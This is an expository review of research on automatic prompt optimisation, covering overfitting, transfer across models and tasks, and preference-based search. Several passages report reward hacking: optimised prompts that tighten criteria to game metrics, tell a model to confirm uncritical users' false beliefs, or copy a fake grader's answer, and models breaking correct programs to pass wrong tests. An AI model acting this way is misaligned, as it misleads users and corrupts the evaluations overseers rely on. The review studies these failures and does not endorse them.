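The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each prompt with the official criteria and flag any hacking. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of PrefPO's and 31% of PrefPO-Minimal's.

GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which can't have deprived the user of anything because they are the user's own requests. One of them requests startup ideas for developing regions and a response in English. IFEval doesn't check the language for that item, so GPT-4.1 treated the English requirement as an unnecessary restriction. The flags measure how far a prompt goes beyond the scoring criteria, not how far it departs from the user's wishes.

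Length may explain much of the difference between the optimisers. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, PrefPO's 4.7 times and PrefPO-Minimal's 2.2 times. GPT-4.1 was told to check every line, so a longer prompt gives it more chances to find something to flag. If every stretch of text as long as an original prompt has the same 12.8% chance of being flagged, the expected rates are 87% for TextGrad (1 − 0.872^14.7), 47% for PrefPO and 26% for PrefPO-Minimal. The measured rates were 86%, 37% and 31%.

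This calculation is crude, since the average lengths cover all the prompts in each pool and vary widely. The flags may still be correct, because long prompts may contain more real restrictions, as the coffee shop poem prompt does. But it means the flag rates alone can't show whether TextGrad is more prone to gaming the criteria or just writes longer prompts. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because comparisons encourage cautious edits and because it rewrites only the losing prompt, which gives hacks less chance to build up. They didn't test either explanation separately.

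No person checked the flags. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times and usually gave the same verdict each time, but a model can be consistently wrong. The study's human raters instead judged how readable, well specified and easy to maintain the prompts were. Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, rated prompts for ten items without knowing which optimiser had written them. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's averaged 2.60.

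The raters agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An average can still be informative when individual ratings are noisy, and GPT-4.1's ratings favoured PrefPO by a similar margin (3.77 to 2.77). But the ratings are weak evidence about the quality of the prompts and no evidence about hacking. Singhal and colleagues also say that hacks make responses worse in ways the metric misses, which is plausible, but they didn't measure response quality.

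### When a stricter limit helps the user

Language models don't count words exactly, so aiming below a limit can be sensible. Suppose the limit is 300 words and the length of a response varies around the prompt's target with a standard deviation of 10 words. If lengths follow the normal distribution and attempts are independent, the chances of staying under the limit are:

| Target length | One attempt | All of 20 attempts |
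|---|---|---|
| 290 words | 84% | 3% |
| 280 words | 98% | 63% |
| 270 words | 99.9% | 97% |
| 200 words | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For a user who needs one essay, 280 words is a reasonable target. If the metric requires 20 passes out of 20, a target of 270 scores better. Lowering the target further to 200 gains almost nothing and makes the user's essay another 70 words shorter, but the score doesn't fall, so it doesn't steer the optimiser back to 270.

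Whether the margin is worth having depends on what the user loses on each side of the limit. Someone filling in a form that cuts off everything after 300 words will gladly give up 20 of them. Someone who wants a thorough summary and chose 300 words as a rough ceiling may prefer one that occasionally runs to 305 over one that reliably stops at 200. Margins on length are also easier to justify than bans on words or punctuation, which may rule out something the user needs. The instruction "At least 50 sentences; aim for about 65" leaves a margin while still allowing a 70th sentence, whereas "exactly 65" turns the target into a new rule.

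GPT-4.1's instructions make a similar distinction. They allow a prompt to suggest 950 to 1,100 words as long as it keeps the real requirement of at least 900. But one of the worked examples of hacking looks like a sensible precaution: the user wants an advertisement template of fewer than 200 words, and the optimised prompt caps it at 150 so that it will still fit once the blanks are filled in. Some of the 37% and 86% are therefore probably changes that a user would welcome.

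### Exploits that the prompt spells out

Judging whether a prompt takes something from the user is easier when the researchers have planted the flaw themselves. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, so they could track both the reward the optimiser was raising and the one they really wanted:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward favours following the hint.
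- Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. The reward favours agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones.
- The model builds a chain of words, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", in which each pair of neighbours belongs to a familiar phrase. It then has to criticise its own chain. The grader reads the criticism, so admitting a weakness can lower the score.

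They ran GEPA on each task and, for comparison, trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. GEPA's prompt for the second task explicitly sorts users into those who consult doctors or lawyers and those who follow advice without review. It tells the model to debunk the first group's suspicions and confirm the second group's, with stock phrases such as "Yes, this is real".

Most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. Models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in the reasoning they wrote before answering. This held on all three tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks that a model can exploit without reasoning first. On a task where the exploit takes planning, such as cheating on a programming test, written reasoning would probably reveal more.

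Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model "sanitise" the prompts by deleting the instructions that described the exploit. The flawed reward generally fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common. The optimised prompts had evidently also contained useful advice, which remained after sanitising.

A sanitised prompt can still be poor. In one demonstration, the researchers shortened the prompt for the second task and then removed the rules about trusting and sceptical users. The remaining instructions tell the model to say there is no scientific evidence, cite stress and fatigue, and recommend steps such as therapy. GEPA had written that advice for sceptical users with false beliefs. Without the rules, the advice applies to everyone, so the model would also recommend therapy to a user whose unusual suspicion is correct.

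Wording left in a sanitised prompt could also preserve part of an exploit. In some versions of the multiple-choice test, the hint was a fake grading script. One sanitised prompt no longer mentioned following hints but still called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the second task, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Hacking was still less common than before sanitising, but a reviewer who looked only for explicit descriptions of the exploit would miss these phrases.

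An optimiser also gains no score by adding an exploit to the prompt if the task model already uses it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimisation. The task became useful only after the researchers reworded the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Wahi likewise points out that an exploit can be present from the start, in which case the edit history won't show when it arrived.

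The search may also miss exploits. On two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from the trained model narrowed the gap, so part of the problem was finding the strategy. Some strategies may also be hard to put into words. An optimised prompt that contains no exploit is therefore only limited evidence that the reward has no flaw.

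### Frequency, detection and removal

None of these experiments can show how often prompt optimisers game their criteria in ordinary use. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately planted the flaws, and Chen and colleagues planted the wrong tests. Singhal and colleagues used ordinary benchmark criteria, but selected prompts that the task model was already failing. Many of their requirements were also counts or bans that a prompt can easily tighten, such as word limits, which a task like sorting support emails into fixed categories doesn't have. Pan and colleagues' work on essays comes closest to a natural task with human judgement as the standard, but it used two old models and no optimised prompt. Gaming does occur outside experiments, and Wahi cites an example of judge-pleasing vocabulary from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), but a single case can't establish how common it is.

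An exploit is easy to detect when the prompt states it as an instruction. Anyone who has the user's request can see that "exactly 65" isn't "at least 50" without running the model. Reading the rubric would not have revealed the problem with the essays, because it was the rubric the researchers intended and the inflated scores came from how the judge applied it. Finding the problem took 23 annotators. Similarly, a prompt optimiser whose judge overrates a certain tone could settle on a prompt that looks harmless, and only people's ratings of the outputs would reveal the problem. PrefPO's flagged cases and GEPA's explicit prompts both come from settings where the exploit was easy to put into words.

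Two attempts to reduce gaming also lowered performance. Telling PrefPO to make minimal changes lowered the share of flagged prompts from 37% to 31%, but it also lowered the pass rate from 82.4% to 75.7%. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on examples with wrong tests. Special cases written to pass a test fell from 435 to 15, while cases of solving a different problem fell only from 249 to 64. The model also did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with accurate tests, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept feedback. Writing special cases was easier to train away than the subtler exploit of solving a different problem, much as explicit instructions were easier to delete from GEPA's prompts than suggestive phrases.

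Deleting an exploit from a prompt leaves the flaw in the metric. Since the deletion usually lowers the score, an optimiser that starts again with the same metric would be rewarded for putting the exploit back. Biddulph and Carroll therefore also propose using optimised prompts to find errors in the reward. If a prompt tells the model to follow hints, developers should remove the hints from the data. If it tells the model to sound confident about its word chains, the grader shouldn't see the self-criticism.

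## Experiments on whether tuned gains hold on new items, tasks and models

A tuned score can be misleading even when users fully agree with the metric. An engineer who raises accuracy from 70% to 85% on the tuning items expects about 85% on next week's requests, and may expect the prompt to keep working on a different model. Researchers can test both expectations without collecting human opinions by keeping the metric fixed and changing only the items, task or model.

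### New items from the same benchmark

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced OPRO, reports that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks. By default, the researchers set aside no validation items and kept the prompt with the best training accuracy. They thought the gap tolerable because the prompts keep the same ranking if they all overfit by a similar amount.

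In two settings with held-out validation items, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. The chosen prompts also mostly beat human-written ones on the test items. These results support using the training score to choose a prompt, but not to predict how well it will do. The accuracy curves are averages over three runs, so they don't show whether the training score ranks the top few candidates correctly.

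The gap between accuracy on tuning items and accuracy on new ones depends partly on the number of tuning items. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tuned prompts on 10, 25, 50 or 100 mathematics questions and tested them on the same number of new ones. With the small model Mistral-7B, accuracy was higher on the tuning questions by 40, 28, 16 and 4 points respectively, though the 40-point gap is a difference of four questions out of ten. Two Llama 2 models showed no such steady decline, and in two of their eight runs accuracy was higher on the new questions.

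Small sets also make scores coarse. With eight items, each is worth 12.5 points, so a prompt can score 75% or 87.5% but nothing in between. A prompt that would answer 75% of all possible questions correctly gets all eight right about one time in ten, and four or fewer right about one time in nine.

Coarse scores also produce ties. Hu and Tang ran MIPROv2 ten times with 16 validation items. In three of the runs, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt. On TREC, a task that sorts questions into types, a larger validation set raised the gain on held-out items from 5.8 to 11.4 points. With the larger set, the reported gain exceeded the held-out gain by 0.7 points instead of 5.5.

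### What the prompt picks up from its training items

Besides selecting a lucky prompt, an optimiser can overfit by writing details of the tuning items into the prompt. To show how much this can inflate accuracy, Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, gave the proposer model the test items as feedback. Accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those items. In their main experiments, they told the proposer model not to reuse any scenario it had seen, and a search for copied eight-word sequences, which would miss paraphrases, found only stock phrases.

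Other experiments found much less overfitting of this kind. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they attached a wrong answer to every training question. If the optimiser were learning from individual answers, these runs should have produced worse prompts, but test accuracy didn't fall significantly on any of the three tasks.

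Accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, and when the training answers were wrong, the model didn't learn them. Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly picks up general advice, such as to reason step by step or stay within the length limit. Such advice doesn't depend on any single answer being correct.

Melcer and colleagues' evidence is stronger for writing prompts than for selecting them. They ran 30 trials of each setting in which every rewrite replaced the old prompt, but only five of each setting in which a rewrite had to beat the old prompt on validation items. With five trials, they would detect even a large effect only 12% of the time. Still, the result makes it seem less likely that a few mislabelled examples will ruin a prompt, although the models in the COBALT experiments did break correct programs to satisfy wrong tests.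 Melcer and colleagues' proposer model saw three questions at a time, whereas Mitra and Mahmud's saw whole sets with the answers, which may be why only the latter could memorise so much.

### Recoveries and regressions

An average can also stay almost still while many individual answers change. Mitra and Mahmud counted recoveries (wrong answers that became right) and regressions (right answers that became wrong) on test items. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for up to three rounds, and GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini followed them. The table shows six of their nine set-ups, with gains in percentage points:

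| Benchmark | Task model | Validation gain | Test gain | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (legal classification) | GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 mini | 20.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 14.3 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
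| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4.1 mini | 23.3 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the optimiser replaced a one-line instruction with a six-step legal procedure. Accuracy on 25 validation items rose from 76% to 96%, but the model got only one more of the 49 hearsay test items right with the new prompt. Seven answers were corrected, but six that had been right were now wrong, which anyone relying on those six would have noticed. With the other model, 17 outcomes changed, also for a net change of one item.

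The counts also help to separate real gains from luck. If each changed outcome were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time, and 10 to 0 about 0.2%. A split of 7 to 6 is to be expected if the prompt makes no difference. Some of the changes may not come from the prompt, because Mitra and Mahmud found that answers also varied when they reran an unchanged prompt.

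Another experiment gave the proposer model a list of the items that its last edit had fixed or broken. In five hearsay runs with the list and five without, the list reduced the number of changed training outcomes from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. Test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without the list.

Of the 19 runs in the study (each of six exam subjects counted separately), 17 returned an edited prompt. Those prompts gained 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the runs, but in three of those, test accuracy fell by one item.

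Giummarra and colleagues also ran a second optimiser, SkillOpt, on HotpotQA. It accepted one edit out of 20, which raised the score on the selection items from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points. On mathematics problems, both optimisers improved held-out scores, GEPA by 7.6 points and SkillOpt by 3.6.

### A simpler search and a longer one

Trying many prompts and keeping the best may account for much of what a complicated optimiser achieves. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a deliberately simple search that, like APE, writes prompts from a few examples and keeps the one that scores highest. The model that writes the prompts gets no feedback on failures and never revises an earlier attempt.

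With GPT-4.1 mini, this search averaged 61.1% on the test items of six benchmarks. GEPA had the same average but used more than twice as many trial runs. The starting prompts averaged 50.2%, and MIPROv2's prompts averaged 56.9%. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA was slightly ahead, at 62.5% to 62.1%. Tuning clearly worked here, since the gain over the starting prompts was large and held on unseen items, but GEPA's more elaborate method added little on average.

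The two methods tied on average, but their results differed by task. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA. The simple search led by 5 points on HoVer, which involves checking claims against several documents, but only after Chen reran it with a much larger budget because it had done badly the first time. With the first run's score, the simple search would have averaged 59.6%. Most of the comparisons use single runs, and Chen doesn't treat them as a ranking.

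On PUPA, GEPA's prompt was four times as long as the one from the simple search and scored 4 points lower. Chen thinks it had accumulated exceptions from particular training cases that didn't apply to the test requests, a form of overfitting that a reader could see in the prompt's text.

A larger search budget can raise or lower test accuracy. On HoVer, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's test accuracy from 45.7% to 54.7%. On a set of mathematics problems, tripling the budget raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy, leaving a gap between them of 21.0 points with one model and 13.5 with the other.

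Chen also reports a 45-point gap on IFBench, where the winning prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's curse, but the budget implies only about 20 candidates and 30 validation items. If every candidate had a true accuracy of about 51.5%, luck would raise the best validation score by around 17 points. Most of the remaining gap probably arose because the validation items were easier than the test items.

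A gap between validation and test scores can reflect both overfitting and a difference in difficulty. In Mitra and Mahmud's AIME run, the starting prompt scored 62.5% on validation problems and 53.3% on test problems before any tuning. They compare gains over the starting prompt, which removes that difference.

How the validation items are chosen can matter as much as how many there are. On AIME with Qwen3 8B, Chen used the first 15 of 45 validation problems and got a prompt that scored 73.3% on those problems and 46.0% on the test. Using a random 15 gave 66.7% on validation and 55.3% on the test, and using all 45 gave 55.6% and 53.3%. The first 15 were evidently unrepresentative, but each setup was run only once, so we can't conclude that 15 random problems are as good as 45.

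### Other tasks

Whether tuning works depends on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. Each optimiser tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers tested the best one on 100 held-out questions. In 49% of the 72 runs, the chosen prompt did worse than a plain, untuned instruction.

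The results depended heavily on the task, although the title suggests that every run is a gamble. On HelpSteer2, which asks for answers to be graded against a rubric in a set data format, all six optimisers beat the plain instruction on average, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task succeeded, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did worse than no tuning. The losses were small, averaging between 0.2 and 0.8 points, so tuning on these three tasks is better described as unhelpful than as harmful.

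Zhang and colleagues say tuning succeeded on HelpSteer2 because Haiku could produce the required format but didn't unless asked. On the other tasks, its ordinary free-form answers were already suitable. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* has a similar null result over six reasoning and fact-checking datasets. Tuned prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, depending on the number of tuning examples, compared with 74.5% for the hand-written starting prompts.

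Zhang and colleagues recommend writing 10 to 20 prompts, testing them on 20 held-out questions, and optimising only if the best beats the plain instruction by more than 2 points. This quick check separated their one success from their three failures. But if each question is marked right or wrong, one question out of 20 is worth 5 points, and the best of 20 prompts will often beat the plain instruction by that much even if all are equally good. To be reliable, the check needs far more questions or a second set on which to test the apparent winner.

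The variation depends partly on how similar a task's items are to each other. Gao and colleagues found that a prompt that helps with one IFBench request tends to help with others, which was not the case for their competition mathematics questions. Adding more IFBench requests therefore gives the optimiser a consistent signal.

Another reason may be that the same kind of edit suits some tasks and not others. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 runs on 11 benchmarks. They compared the change in accuracy after edits that added a certain feature with the change after edits that didn't, weighting the pairs so that the earlier prompts were similar. Four of the associations remained significant after a correction for the number of tests:

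| What the edit added | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy (points) | Datasets behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 | One |
| Requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 | One |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics word problems | −10.3 | Two, but mostly one |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 | Two |

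The result for brevity is the most convincing because it appears in both logic datasets and has an obvious explanation, which is that a model told to be brief may skip the reasoning it needs. The result for reminders is weaker because the mathematics prompts began at about 97% accuracy, which left far more room to fall than to rise, and because an optimiser may add reminders precisely when a prompt is scoring poorly. Gong and Wen acknowledge the second problem and present all four results as associations rather than effects. They didn't test finished prompts on other tasks.

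The OPRO researchers tested whether tuned prompts carry over to new tasks, though only closely related ones. They tuned prompts on one set of mathematics word problems and tried them on two others. The best known of these prompts, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 95.3% and 54.3% on the two new sets with the PaLM 2-L model. The highest scores from untuned prompts were 87.5% and 48.4%. Advice this general should carry over more easily than a page of rules about one company's emails.

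### Other models

Changing the task model can reverse the results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Amazon Nova Lite, the number of optimisers that beat the plain instruction fell from six to one on HelpSteer2 but rose from one to four on another task. They conclude that a tuned prompt won't outlast the next model release, but their two models came from different companies, so they didn't test an upgrade from one version of a model to the next.

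Several teams have taken prompts tuned on one model and used them unchanged on another. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), the prompts raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points with the model they came from and 1.3 points with three others. They helped the other models write code and predict errors, but slightly lowered their average accuracy at predicting a program's inputs or outputs.

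*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser for questions about images. Prompts that the optimiser tuned on three older models scored 71.5% to 73.1% when used on Qwen3.5-4B. They scored higher than a prompt TextGrad tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself (70.3%), but lower than the prompt the new optimiser tuned on that model (75.0%).

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that 31 of 49 prompt transfers between models raised accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when 11 models exchanged prompts on a test of whether one statement follows from another. About 90% of each model's answers stayed the same.

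The experiment closest to an ordinary model upgrade used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that a program tunes directly instead of words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) took soft prompts for detecting objects in images from Qwen3-VL-8B and applied them to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They improved the newer model's performance by an average of 2.9 points on 13 of 20 datasets but reduced it by an average of 3.1 points on the other seven, for an overall average gain of 0.8 points. An engineer who changes models should therefore test the old prompt against a plain one on the new model before deciding whether to keep it or tune again.

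### What a held-out test can establish

A held-out set no longer gives an unbiased estimate once someone uses it to choose a prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) covers 12 optimiser runs for detecting toxic text in several languages. On 1,000 test examples, the best saved candidate seemed 2.1 points better than the prompt the optimiser returned. The researchers then removed the bias by picking the best candidate on one half of the examples and comparing it with the returned prompt on the other half. The candidates were practically equivalent, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than 1.1 points from using the optimiser's choice.

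Running the optimiser several times shows how much the result depends on chance in the search, since each run can return a different prompt. If the gains from separate runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3. Reporting only the best of the five would bring back the selection bias. Testing one finished prompt five times on the same 30 mathematics problems averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but does not reduce the uncertainty from using only 30 problems.

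Early stopping ends a run when validation accuracy stops improving, which leaves fewer chances to pick a prompt that scored well by luck. The OPRO researchers suggest it, and it would probably have helped in Chen's long mathematics runs. It can also end a run too soon. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay runs, validation accuracy fell from 68% to 44% in the first round, then climbed to 80% by the third. But the third-round prompt scored slightly worse on the test than the starting prompt, so neither the early drop nor the later rise was a good guide to test performance.

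The main benefit of checking rewrites on validation items may be the chance to choose among several, although the check is meant to keep bad ones out. On the puzzles about liars, Melcer and colleagues found that picking the best of five rewrites at each step gave significantly better prompts than accepting every rewrite, while checking a single rewrite against the current prompt gave no significant improvement.

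These precautions test whether the score is stable. A prompt that does well on held-out items from the same benchmark will probably score about as well on more items of that kind, but this doesn't show that users prefer its outputs.

One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts stated that the liar puzzles always have definite answers and instructed the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely. In fact, the correct answer is occasionally "unknown", because the clues don't settle whether a person is telling the truth. The false claim got into the prompt after an LLM judge wrongly marked down an answer of "unknown" on an undecidable puzzle.

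When the researchers tested the prompt's eight parts separately, the instruction never to answer "unknown" was the one that made the difference to accuracy. It raised the score because the model gave up too easily and most of its "unknown" answers were wrong. The gain held on the held-out puzzles because undecidable cases were just as rare among them. When the feedback used the correct answers instead of a judge, the optimiser usually wrote more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", but the model scored lower. With the higher-scoring prompt, the model would probably give a confident wrong answer to a puzzle that has no solution.

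## Putting human preferences into the loop

When a fixed score doesn't match what people want, the obvious remedy is to ask them. People can compare outputs side by side during the search, and the optimiser can keep the prompts whose outputs they choose. Alternatively, engineers can collect human labels beforehand, tune an LLM judge until it matches them, and then optimise prompts against the judge. Tuning a judge takes far less of people's time, but the optimiser then relies on a proxy for their preferences again.

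### Searching by comparison

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, consider a user who has no answer key and can't reliably score a response, but can say which of two responses is better. Their algorithm, APOHF, assumes that every prompt x has a hidden score u(x). The chance that the user prefers the response from prompt x₁ to the one from prompt x₂ is then

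P(x₁ beats x₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x₁) − u(x₂)))

Two prompts with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. APOHF starts with a pool of prompts that a language model has written from a few examples or from the user's first attempt, and then works as follows:

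1. Represent each prompt as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict hidden scores from those numbers. Training looks for the scores that make the user's past choices most likely.
2. Take the prompt with the highest predicted score.
3. Pair it with the prompt that has the highest sum of predicted score and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for prompts unlike those already compared.
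4. Show the user a response from each prompt, record the choice and return to step 1.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest predicted score among those compared.

Researchers call this a dueling-bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who has to learn which slot machine pays best by playing them. The choice of pairs matters, since APOHF did much worse when Lin and colleagues picked them at random. It also did worse without the uncertainty bonus.

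The human feedback in all three APOHF experiments was simulated. On 30 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, a program measured each prompt's accuracy on labelled examples, put the accuracies into the formula as hidden scores and drew a choice at random. For image prompts, the hidden score was an image's similarity to one made from a secretly chosen prompt. In the third experiment, where the task was to pick the best response to a request, it was a reward model's score. The results show that APOHF can recover a hidden score from noisy choices, but not that people's choices follow such a score, which the simulation assumes.

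The simulated user did at least make noisy choices. If accuracy enters the formula on a scale from 0 to 1, as the paper describes, the user prefers a prompt that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 70% of the time in only 55% of comparisons. Even so, accuracy at naming the opposite of a word rose from 45% to 70% in 10 rounds. Accuracy at picking the larger of two animals rose from 30% to 100%, but that took 120 rounds, which is a lot to ask of a real person for one prompt. The winning instruction also ended with a stray list of animals ("wildebeest shark elk pit bull manatee").

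### A judge in the person's place

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, consider human comparisons impractical at scale and use an LLM judge instead. Their optimiser, PDO, counts how often each prompt beats each rival rather than fitting hidden scores. It ranks prompts by Copeland score, which is the number of rivals a prompt beats more than half the time.

PDO chooses the next pair by Double Thompson Sampling. Suppose one prompt has won 7 of its 10 duels with another. PDO treats the true win rate as uncertain, with an average of 67%, and draws a random value from the plausible range. It makes such draws for the prompts that could still be the best, and picks the one that beats the most rivals in them. It then draws again to pick the opponent most likely to beat that prompt, leaving out any that are already certain to lose. Pairs with few duels have wide ranges,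 so they can still be chosen. At intervals, a proposer model writes a variant of the leading prompt, but unlike in PrefPO, it doesn't receive the judge's explanations.

PDO had the best accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks among methods that use no answer key. How well it works depends on whether the judge can recognise a correct answer. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 89% of the time on a task that involved tracking swapped objects, but only 59% of the time on a geometry task, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time. With Llama as the judge, the prompt ranked first out of 20 on the geometry task was only about the sixth to eighth most accurate.

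On MS MARCO, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine, Llama both guided the search for prompts and graded the final answers. It might have favoured prompts that matched its own biases, so Wu and colleagues had four other models grade some of the same outputs. On a five-point scale, PDO scored 0.18 points higher than SPO, another optimiser that relies on a judge, when Llama graded the answers, and 0.09 to 0.20 points higher when the other models did. The lead therefore doesn't depend on one model's biases, although it was half as large when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader.

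They also had ten graduate students each compare PDO's and SPO's outputs on 20 questions, without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of the students sided with the output that Llama had scored higher. That is encouraging, but 20 questions are very few. If the judge were right on 17 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 62% to 97%. Adding raters wouldn't narrow this interval much, because they all see the same questions.

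Wu and colleagues also used only questions where Llama had scored the two outputs differently, so the check can't detect differences that people notice but Llama's scores don't reflect. Llama had a reference answer when it assigned those scores, but the judge used during the search did not, so the students' choices don't test that judge. Both outputs came from optimised prompts, so the check also doesn't show whether optimisation improved on the original prompt.

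### A penalty for moving away from the start

A search can drift towards prompts that exploit a flaw in the judgements, whoever makes them. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, discourage this with a penalty. They train a small language model to rewrite each user's request before a larger model, which stays fixed, answers it. Training maximises

average reward − λ × KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀)

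Here ρ is the probability of each possible rewrite, ρ₀ is that probability before training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from ρ₀. The reward comes from a model trained on preferences. The optimal ρ gives each rewrite a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/λ), where R is the average reward of the responses it leads to.

Suppose the small model initially produces a plain rewrite 90% of the time, with a reward of 0.5, and an elaborate one 10% of the time, with a reward of 0.8. With the penalty λ set to 1, the elaborate rewrite's share rises only to 13%, while with λ = 0.1 it rises to 69%. The higher penalty protects most users if the extra 0.3 is a mistake by the reward model, but denies them the benefit if the improvement is real.

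Since the larger model is fixed, the KL divergence of its outputs can't exceed that of the rewrites. The earlier bound on growth in the proxy gap, W√(KL/2), therefore applies here. It covers only growth from the starting behaviour, so any flaw that was there before training remains.

Trivedi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far rewriting can fall short of retraining the larger model. Both methods are measured by the same reward, so the bound holds whether or not that reward matches what people want. In the experiments, GPT-4 compared responses with and without rewriting in 12 comparisons of 100 samples each. Rewriting won 11, often by about two to one, and tied the other. The evaluation also used a reward model, but no human raters.

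### Tuning the judge first

Judges have prompts too, so an optimiser can tune them. Three experiments from 2026 did this with different kinds of data. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) tuned a grading rubric on HelpSteer2, in which people rated assistants' responses from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) used FairBotBench, 600 online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. Its method, RubricForge, used no human labels. A program checked whether the agent had left the database in the right state, and the judge had to predict the result of that check from the transcript.

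| Study | Standard | Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Human ratings | Rank correlation | 0.555 | 0.674 |
| Kleinkop and colleagues | Human ratings | Average error on a five-point scale | about 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Quinn and colleagues | Program's check | Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.774 |

The HelpSteer2 figures are averages over six judge models. They come from the 400 responses used to select the rubric, so 0.674 is probably too high. When Acharya and colleagues used the same optimiser on a sentiment task, accuracy rose by 5.9 points on the validation items but only 0.1 points on new ones. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain on HelpSteer2, since picking the best of up to 15 one-off rewrites on the same responses gave a lower average correlation than the original rubric did.

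Some of the tuned rubric's rules would make it an awkward target metric. One requires a score of at least 4 unless the judge can name a specific factual claim that is clearly wrong and central to the answer. This may match how generous the human raters were, but a prompt optimiser would get little reward for improving an answer that has no such error. Other rules set how the criteria are combined into an overall score. The tuning metric covered only the five separate criteria, so the gain in correlation is no evidence that these rules are right.

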